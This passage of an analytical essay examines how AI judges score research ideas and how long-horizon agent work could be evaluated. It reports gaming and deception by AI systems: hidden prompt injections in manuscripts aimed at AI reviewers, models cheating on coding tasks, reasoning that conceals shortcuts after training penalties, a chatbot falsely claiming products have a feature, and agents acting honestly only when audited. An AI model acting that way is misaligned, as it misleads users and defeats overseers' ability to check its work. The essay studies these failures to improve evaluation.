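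In one published example, the judge correctly chose a paper on an algorithm for training AI models over one on generating training data, reasoning that data methods change quickly and optimisation algorithms last longer. That is a sensible forecast of citations, and an experienced researcher might have made it, but it does not depend on whether the algorithm works.

### Using the judge to reward ideas

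Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a second model to propose research. This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes the title and abstract of a possible follow-up. Scoring a single idea is hard, so the model writes *G* ideas for the same paper and the judge compares every idea with every other. The reward for idea *i* is its share of wins,

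*rᵢ* = [1 / (*G* − 1)] × Σ *s*(*i*, *j*),

where the sum covers all the other ideas *j*, and *s*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the judge prefers *i* to *j* and 0 otherwise. Tong and colleagues used groups of eight, which require 28 comparisons. An idea that beats five of its seven rivals earns 5/7, or about 0.71.

The average reward in each group is always one half, however good or bad the ideas are. The model can therefore learn from the tournament which of its eight attempts the judge ranks highest, but not whether all eight are worthless.

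The team tested the result by having three other AI models vote on whether the trained or the untrained model had the better idea. The trained 30-billion-parameter model won 81.5 percent of the time, and 83.0 percent when the starting papers came from later in the year. When the team repeated the training with a judge that was not trained on citations, the idea generator still won 73.0 and 70.5 percent of the time, respectively. Most of the improvement over 50 percent therefore came from training against any reasonable AI judge, and the citation data added less.

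The evaluation is also circular. The judge was trained to predict which of two abstracts would get more citations if both appeared at the same time, and the three voting models answered the same question. On the team's own test, they were 84.4 percent accurate for real papers. But real abstracts describe work that somebody has done, while an idea generator can write an attractive abstract for an experiment that would fail. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out any of the ideas.

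### A separate test against historical ideas

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried to reduce both problems. They object that the earlier judge compares papers with different aims, so it may respond to a popular topic or to the way an abstract phrases its results. Their reward model scores an idea as an answer to a stated research goal. They had a language model extract a goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers and told it to leave out the results.

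They then divided each paper's citations by its age in years and sorted the papers into five groups, from almost no citations (group 0) to at least 40 a year (group 4). The reward for a new idea is

*r* = 5 × (predicted group) / 4,

so an idea in the top predicted group earns 5 and one in the next group earns 3.75. The reward model put 48.0 percent of test papers in the right group, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5 and about 20 percent for guessing. It was within one group of the right answer 91 percent of the time.

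That accuracy does not show how much the model learned about ideas, because a fashionable goal can predict citations by itself. Kale and colleagues adjusted for a paper's age but not its subfield, whereas Tong and colleagues matched papers on both. This weakness matters less when the reward model trains an idea generator, because the generator's competing ideas all address the same goal.

Kale and colleagues used half of the papers to train the reward model and the other half to train and test the generator. This made it harder for the generator to benefit from anything the reward model had memorised. The final test used three OpenAI models instead of the reward model. Each was given a goal, the real paper's idea and the generated idea, and judged whether the generated idea was impactful compared with the real one. The table gives the share of the 7,472 ideas that passed.

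| Evaluator | Untrained generator | After imitating real papers | After training on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority of the three | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

The generator trained on the reward did better with all three evaluators, which is better evidence than a high score from the reward model used to train it. But the share of its ideas rated good varied enormously between evaluators, so the 51.7 percent means very little as an absolute figure. Kale and colleagues also report scores that give more weight to success against well-cited papers. Some of these are lower than their formula allows. For GPT-4.1, the score should be at least 2.0, but they report 1.75.

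One of their examples suggests what the training may have encouraged. The goal was to detect attempts to fool face-recognition systems. Before training, the generator described a plausible design in general terms. After training on the reward, its proposal named the system's parts, gave more technical detail and reported state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets, although nobody had built the system. The evaluation rightly praised the idea as concrete and specific, but a proposal should lose marks for reporting invented results.

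### Comparing ideas with what happened next

Evaluators can test research ideas against later papers instead of relying on opinion. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) gave AI systems only papers from before June 2023, asked them for research ideas, and then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches. An idea scored well if its best match had many citations or appeared at a leading conference, and scored zero if it matched nothing.

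Half of the 200 ideas came from a system that searched the earlier literature first, and half from the same model without a search. A separate AI judge gave the two groups nearly equal average marks, 7.44 and 7.40 out of ten. But 81 percent of the ideas based on a search matched a later paper, compared with 42 percent of the others. The judge gave 8 out of ten to a broad proposal about applying game theory to AI alignment, which matched no later paper. It gave a lower mark to a specific idea about image generation that a later paper pursued.

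Among the ideas based on a search, those the judge rated more novel tended to score worse against real papers, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be right, but the method itself produces some of the correlation, because a new idea is less likely to have a close match within 30 months. The model's training data also ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate.

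The most direct way to test research ideas is to carry them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang recruited 43 researchers to each carry out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or an AI model. Other experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness before anyone tried them and 4.13 for effectiveness afterwards, while the human ideas averaged 4.83 before and 4.78 afterwards.

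The final difference is too small to show that the human ideas were better, and newer models may produce better ideas. The fall in the AI ideas' scores matters more, because human experts gave the early scores. If experts overrate AI ideas when judging them from written descriptions, a judge trained on abstracts probably will too.

### Do AI reviewers agree with experts?

Most AI reviewers have not been trained on later outcomes. A developer or funder gives a general model the instructions written for human reviewers and asks for a verdict, which researchers then compare with experts' verdicts. They usually measure agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two judges rank the work in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

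*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model that could run on the funder's own secure computers. The study averaged ten Gemma scores for each application. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared a stronger model, GPT-5 Pro, with the experts whom The Unjournal pays to evaluate papers in economics and social science.

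| Work under review | Model with an expert | One expert with another |
|---|---|---|
| British grants, first reviewers | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| British grants, panel members | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| The Unjournal's papers, overall rating | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The grant figures probably understate what AI models can do, because the models were given only two sections of each application and much stronger models now exist. Panel members saw the first reviewers' scores before giving their own, which may have made them agree more with one another.

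The Unjournal comparison covers 45 papers, and its margins of error are wide. The correlation between experts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.66. GPT-5 Pro also looks worse on a measure that counts the size of the differences between ratings as well as their order, with a correlation of 0.34 against 0.57 between experts. Its ratings bunched towards the middle of the scale and averaged 80.6 out of 100, while the experts' averaged 74.2. Klotzbücher and colleagues could not rule out that the model's training data included some of the papers or discussions of them.

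Reviewers can give similar ratings for different reasons, so their criticisms need to be compared too. The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal* describes early results, including a paper on forest regrowth that GPT-5 Pro rated 37 points higher than the experts did. The experts' most important criticism was that information from the period being predicted had leaked into the training data. GPT-5 Pro seems to have missed this, yet an AI model that compared the two reviews reported a 75 percent match. For another paper, it reported a 90 percent match between criticisms of two different errors. People still need to check such comparisons, which weakens the case for using AI reviewers to save labour. The Unjournal spends about $1,700 on each paper and thinks a reliable AI reviewer might cut that to about $400.

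Agreement with experts is also a doubtful goal when the experts are biased. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) compared language model scores with expert scores for 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships in 1994. The best correlation was 0.33, a little over half the correlation between the experts themselves. But Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold had found that women in this same set of applications needed to be much more productive than men to get the same score, so a model that agreed perfectly with those reviewers would have repeated their bias.

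The model that did best on the Swedish applications agreed with experts more when it saw only the title and summary than when it saw the full text. *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2024) found the same for 6,220 impact case studies from Britain's 2021 research assessment. It compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with departments' published averages, and agreement varied greatly between fields. A summary contains little of the evidence that a benefit occurred, so the model was probably recognising the kind of claim that panels tend to reward. Such a model might help a panel spot an inconsistent score, but it cannot replace checking the evidence.

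AI reviewers may be more useful for finding faults than for judging importance. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, which added a clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. The reviews contained no scores, took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 each. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers rated them above human reviews for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, whereas someone deciding what a contribution is worth most needs to know which faults matter. Nearly half of the reviewers and organisers who answered said the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught.

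The Spanish foundation La Caixa gives a model a more limited role. The model picks out the weakest applications, and two experts look at them quickly. The foundation rejects an application without a full review only if both experts agree that it is weak. Sandström and Thelwall report that this has slightly reduced the number of reviews needed. It also limits the harm to applicants whom the model underrates.

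### Prestige, style and hidden instructions

An AI reviewer can favour famous institutions, as human reviewers do. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the same ten papers repeatedly under invented names, with Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities as the author's institution. In every field, papers received lower quality scores when they were attributed to the less prestigious universities. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and less certain, and the model dates from 2024.

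*Justice in Judgment* (2025) also reports a bias towards highly ranked institutions. It found that the probabilities models assigned to each possible rating revealed preferences that their final ratings did not. An audit that checks only final ratings could therefore miss a bias that shows up when a decision is close. In a few cases the models favoured lower-ranked institutions, perhaps because developers had trained them to be fair.

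Removing names may not be enough to prevent this. Before Howell and colleagues changed the titles and abstracts, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, because its training data had included earlier versions or news coverage. Telling a model to ignore names, as Klotzbücher and colleagues did, is probably even less effective. Howell and colleagues cite research in which such instructions often reduced bias only superficially.

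Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes 18 manuscripts, found in July 2025, that contained instructions in white or microscopic text for AI reviewers to be favourable. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which hidden instructions led AI reviewers to give higher ratings and report fewer weaknesses. A journal can detect such instructions by comparing the text in the file with what a person sees on the page.

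Ordinary rewriting is harder to police because journals cannot forbid authors to improve their prose. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* summarises one experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their meaning raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. Another experiment found a rise of 0.45 points. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) tested reworded abstracts on 100 papers, and AI reviewers judged the papers sounder and more significant although the science was the same. Clearer writing deserves some credit, but it does not make an experiment more sound.

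An author with access to the same AI reviewer could also try many versions and submit the one with the highest score, as on a contest leaderboard. Klotzbücher and colleagues recommend that anyone using an AI reviewer first try to manipulate it, and keep checking it against new human evaluations. For a judge that rewards research ideas, the equivalent check would be to carry out a random sample of the ideas it scores highly and some that it rejects. Tong and colleagues suggest trying out some of their model's ideas in future work. That would cost far more than another vote by AI models, but it could reveal that the ideas a judge scores highly do not work.

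## How could long-horizon AI work be judged?

Carrying out a research idea tests it better than having AI models vote on it again, and AI agents now carry out long tasks themselves. Developers can keep a complete record of each attempt, including a decision that caused trouble hundreds of steps later. This gives them more evidence than any prize committee has had. But agents differ from human contestants, so some lessons from human prizes fit them better than others.

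### How an AI system differs from a human contestant

A prize gives people a reason to behave differently, whereas training changes the model itself. If the Royal Agricultural Society had given a medal to a poor plough, the inventor would still have known how the plough performed in a field. A model that gets a high reward for poor work becomes more likely to do similar work again, and further training of this sort can weaken its earlier good habits.

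Developers can also rerun an attempt from the same point with a different decision, which uses some computing time, and compare the results to estimate the original decision's counterfactual value. This stops working once the task has affected the world outside the computer, because developers can't reset those effects, such as a customer's memory of an email.

Another difference is volume. Long-running agents can do more than their users can follow and evaluate, as *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out. Optimism's voters could not keep up with 640 projects, and a large team of agents can produce far more than that.

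Prestige probably matters much less to AI systems than to human inventors. Medals seem to have motivated inventors more than cash did, but an AI system has no obvious use for a medal, although the company that built it may want one. A model's beliefs about its judge do seem to matter. *Why Do Models Task Game* examines why models exploit the scoring of a task instead of doing what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek V4 Pro did this depended on its beliefs about whether it was being overseen, how capable the grader was and whether partial success would earn points.

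### Can a model recognise the better decision in advance?

If a judge could recognise a good decision when the agent made it, the judge would not need to wait for the result. *The Tasteful Agent* tests whether models can do this with Taste-Bench, a set of 502 questions released in September 2026. Each question cuts off a recorded attempt where the agent could go in either of two directions, and a model has to choose one. The rest of the record determines the correct answer. This is a form of hindsight evaluation, which means scoring a decision with knowledge of what followed from it.

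The forks come from 2,677 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at software tasks and 1,132 attempts by older models at AI research tasks. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, searched these records by comparing a successful attempt with a failed attempt at the same task and looking for where they diverged. It also looked for detours, in which an agent tried one approach, ran into a failure and then succeeded with another.

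In one research task, an agent had to repair a language model after someone had damaged its table of word representations. The numbers in the table were unusually small. The agent could try rescaling the whole table by different amounts or retrain only the table. Retraining worked better, even though both options look reasonable and the small numbers make rescaling seem more promising. It cut the model's error score from 10.5 to 7.4, while the best rescaling only reached 10.1.

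The search produced 4,657 possible forks, and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected most of them. Four other models then answered the remaining questions from the wording of the options alone, and the team dropped any that all four got right. The team also dropped any question unless all four models confirmed the answer after reading the full record. Two people later checked a sample of 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had removed. After seeing the outcomes, they agreed with the recorded answer in 170 of the 172 judgements where they had a clear preference.

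A model has to choose correctly with the options in both orders, as in the tests of the citation-trained judge, so random guessing scores 25 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 59.7 percent. It had also written the questions, which may have helped, but GPT-5.5 scored almost the same. Models released since the test may do better.

| What shows which direction is better | Questions | Average score of the 14 models |
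|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact visible before the decision | 158 | 62.3% |
| Hints visible before the decision | 219 | 42.9% |
| The first observation after the decision | 56 | 31.5% |
| A later test or further work | 69 | 21.0% |

The fall is steep, though the last row is based on only 69 questions. A model that leans towards whichever option comes first fails the two-order test more often than a coin does, so the row's score of 21.0 percent does not mean that models choose worse than a coin would. Removing questions with revealing wording probably also lowered the score, by leaving a larger share of questions with misleading wording.

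Extra reasoning did not improve accuracy. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting changed GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2, both within the margin of error. Both models reasoned longest about the kind of fork in the last row, where they were least accurate. The missing evidence would apparently have come from work that the agent had not yet done.

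The answers also depend partly on luck, because many of them compare one attempt in each direction. Suppose the better direction succeeds 60 percent of the time and the worse one 40 percent (these numbers are invented). If only one of the two attempts succeeds, there is just a 69 percent chance that it took the better direction. A developer who ran each direction 50 times would find the better one ahead about 97 percent of the time. The benchmark's filters remove forks where the result looks accidental, but they cannot replace repeated runs.

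Even so, the team improved a model's accuracy by training it on reasoning written with hindsight. They gave one copy of Qwen3.6-27B, a medium-sized open model, the right answer to each software question and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained another copy to reproduce that reasoning without seeing the answer. The second copy's accuracy rose from 30.0 to 47.9 percent on tasks that were not used in training.

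The team also turned the trained model's choices into written advice for an agent working on 41 software tasks. The agent succeeded 14.6 percent of the time without advice, 33.7 percent with it, and 39.0 percent with advice that was always right. But earlier attempts at the same tasks had revealed the important decision points, and an agent facing a new task would have to find them itself. The team did not report results for advice from the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better judgement.

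### Rating advice after its consequences

People who provide feedback for training usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it. If the answer is advice, the rating depends on what they expect to happen, and the advice itself shapes that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings rewards a model for raising people's hopes. The immediate rating is roughly

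average value of the outcomes the person *expects* after reading the advice,

while the developer wants to increase

average value of the outcomes that *follow* when the person acts on it.

Exaggeration increases the expected value without improving the outcome, and may make it worse by leading the person to a bad choice.

One remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, has the evaluator rate advice only after seeing its simulated result. A simulated user acts on the advice, and a model predicts what happens next. The evaluator can therefore judge the consequences without waiting for them or exposing a real person to bad advice.

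Liang and colleagues tried this on a shopping chatbot. Each customer needs a certain feature, and only the chatbot can look up which items have it. Buying an item with the feature is worth up to 1, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying an item without it is worth −1. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, so the customer bought one. The chatbot trained on simulated hindsight said none did, and the customer bought nothing.

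They then had 200 people use one chatbot or the other.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before learning the outcome, so an evaluator relying on immediate ratings could not have told which one was misleading its customers.

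The chatbots were small models, and the task was much easier to simulate than research. A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but it has to predict whether an experiment will work. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to exaggerate, as long as its predictions do not depend on what the chatbot said. This is easy to arrange in a shop, because the chatbot's claims do not change the television. With a research plan, the simulator has to read the plan to predict the result, so a model could learn to write plans that get overly favorable predictions.

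### When nobody can safely wait for the outcome

Some work can't safely be judged by waiting for its outcome, because a bad outcome would be a disaster. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that research whether the next generation of AI is safe to deploy. Their work contributes to an estimate of the chance that the new system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own goals. If the estimate is too low, the developer may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

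Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute call much of this research "hard to supervise". It has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Researchers have to decide, for instance, how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a system's behaviour elsewhere. They also have to combine many results that share assumptions, which is easy to get wrong even if every result is sound.

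Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator starts with a 50 percent chance that a system is scheming and reads ten reassuring papers. Each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. If all ten depend on one assumption and together provide no more evidence than one paper, the chance is still about 33 percent.

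Human researchers make such mistakes as well, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI agents to be harder to catch. Training on human approval discourages only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same errors. They may also make errors that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested. Some of their arguments may be too unfamiliar for any human to follow. Obvious misbehaviour is already common on tasks that cannot be done honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time.

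Science often recovers from poor judgement by trying again. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave it up only after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this process has worked well in physics. But they think it works less well where theories are hard to test, and that safety researchers cannot rely on it when one error could be catastrophic.

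The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a related worry in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. In principle, developers could train an AI system on long-run results, such as whether a business strategy made money, but those results are slow to arrive and scarce. Even if a developer ran a thousand businesses at once, for a year each, a decade would allow only ten successive rounds of learning.

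One reader replied that people eventually notice bad work. A company with a poor head of marketing, for example, sees that it has no new customers. An owner could promise an AI system a reward for making $1 billion, then wait a year before paying while lawyers and accountants looked for fraud. The reader also argued that a capable system may not need many long-run examples, since the people who went to the moon didn't need practice at going there. The reader accepted that the argument fails for bridges and alignment research, where failure comes late and does enormous damage.

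The reply is fairly persuasive for ordinary business, but the company with no new customers still has to work out whether the marketing or the product was at fault. A failure can also take decades to show. Thirty-nine years passed between Fibiger's report that worms caused cancer and the experiment by Hitchcock and Bell that contradicted it.

### Looking at the reasoning instead

An evaluator who cannot wait for the outcome can look at how the agent reached its decision. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the evaluator can sometimes find a shortcut there that is not visible in the finished work. A developer might therefore want to penalise any reasoning that mentions a shortcut.

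*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The number of shortcuts discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the training by what the model wrote would have seen a large improvement and missed the unmentioned shortcuts.

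Long's *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique* discusses a rule proposed by Zvi Mowshowitz, a founder of the AI Alignment Prize. The rule is that developers should train only on a model's final output, because training on the reasoning teaches the model to disguise it. Google's result fits that prediction, and the company cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

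A badly chosen reward can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour, then used other models to check the reasoning for signs of it. On a scale where a perfect monitor scores 1, the highest score was 0.34, and a stronger monitor raised the average by only about 0.1. In some coding tasks, the reasoning had shrunk to short phrases that did not reveal the behaviour.

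Monitors may still help people decide what to check. Sun and colleagues collected 100 software sessions in which a user had objected to one of the agent's decisions, such as deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. They showed models only the record before the objection and asked which decision the user should have checked. The best of eight models scored about 0.52 out of 1, even with a tool that organised the evidence. Users' later complaints are an easy way to identify an agent's mistakes, though they only cover the ones users noticed.

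### Scoring now and auditing later

Developers can also combine a quick score with a slow verdict. They give every piece of work an early score, choose a random share *p* to audit later, and correct the score of each audited piece:

corrected score = early score + (late verdict − early score) / *p*.

The other pieces keep their early scores. Dividing by *p* makes each audited piece count for the unaudited ones as well.

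The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the early score is 0.6, the true value is 0.2 and the developer audits one piece in ten. An audited piece gets

0.6 + (0.2 − 0.6) / 0.1 = −3.4.

Nine pieces at 0.6 and one at −3.4 add up to 2, so the average is 0.2. The correction recovers the true value on average, even though the early score was three times that value.

The disadvantage is that a single corrected score is noisy. Its standard deviation is 1.2, six times the value being measured, so the developer has to average over many pieces. The table shows how many pieces the developer needs to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.05, if every piece has the same early score and true value as before.

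| Share audited | Score of an audited piece | Standard deviation | Pieces needed | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.2 | 0.4 | 64 | 32 |
| 10% | −3.4 | 1.2 | 576 | 58 |
| 1% | −39.4 | 4.0 | 6,336 | 63 |

The number of audits needed grows very little as the share of work audited falls, so a developer whose agents produce thousands of similar pieces of work can audit a tiny fraction of them. A foundation that makes 30 grants a year could not. A more accurate early score also reduces the noise. If the early score were off by 0.3 instead of 0.6, the standard deviation with one audit in ten would fall from 1.2 to 0.3.

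People would be unlikely to accept such a scheme, because a contestant selected for an audit could owe money. A training procedure can use negative rewards, but developers often limit extreme rewards to keep training stable, and a limit can undo the correction. If no score can fall below zero, the average in the example is 0.54 instead of 0.2.

The audits have to be random and unpredictable to the agent. An agent that worked honestly when it expected an audit and took shortcuts otherwise would give the auditors nothing to correct, so its average would stay at 0.6. The findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest this is a realistic danger. Developers may audit suspicious work more often, as long as every piece has some chance of being audited and they divide each correction by that piece's chance.

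The corrected average is also only as accurate as the late verdict. If the auditors give a score of 0.5 when the true value is 0.2, the average will approach 0.5 however many pieces they examine. Auditors who share the early judge's mistakes won't correct them. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks in *The Horizon Gap* and found that researchers deal with the weakness of a single final reward by scoring individual steps. They warn that the step scores used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may depend on the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

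By the time a verdict arrives, the developer may have retrained or replaced the agent that did the work. Retraining the reward model on the audits would probably be more useful, since the reward model can also score later agents. For alignment research, there may be no safe late verdict. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing supervision methods on substitutes, such as finished research problems whose answers appeared after a model's training data ended, or tasks that only experts can judge.

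### How much of this rests on human evidence?

Some of these choices have support from both people and AI systems. Others are inferences from one to the other.

| Design choice | Human evidence | Does it apply to AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Score results instead of descriptions | Experts gave AI-written research ideas lower marks once people had carried them out | Partly tested, on shopping advice and software tasks |
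| Hide the final test and limit feedback | Netflix chose its winner on ratings whose scores it had never published | Very likely, because repeated scoring leaks information whoever submits the work |
| Use judges with different backgrounds | Larger panels help little if reviewers share their errors | Inference, though copies of one model probably share more errors than people do |
| Audit a random sample, including rejected work | Studies of NIH grants could rarely follow the applications that panels turned down | Inference; the arithmetic holds, but such noisy scores may be hard to train on |
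| Keep rewards weak if they miss part of the job | Multitask theory, and cash bonuses that brought *Science* more submissions but no more published papers | Inference; limiting how far training moves a model may have a similar effect |
| Do not reward the explanation | Academics admitted exaggerating in the impact statements that funders required | Tested in Google's accidental training run |
| Judge the same work several times | Little so far, since repeated juries are only a proposal | Inference |

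Evidence about fairness to contestants is harder to apply to AI agents. Harrison had a strong complaint when the Board of Longitude added conditions after he had worked for decades. An agent has no savings or career at risk, so its developer can change the test without warning, and an unfamiliar test is harder to game. A company that enters its agents in someone else's contest is closer to Harrison's position, because it has paid for the work and can lose that money if the judges change the rules.
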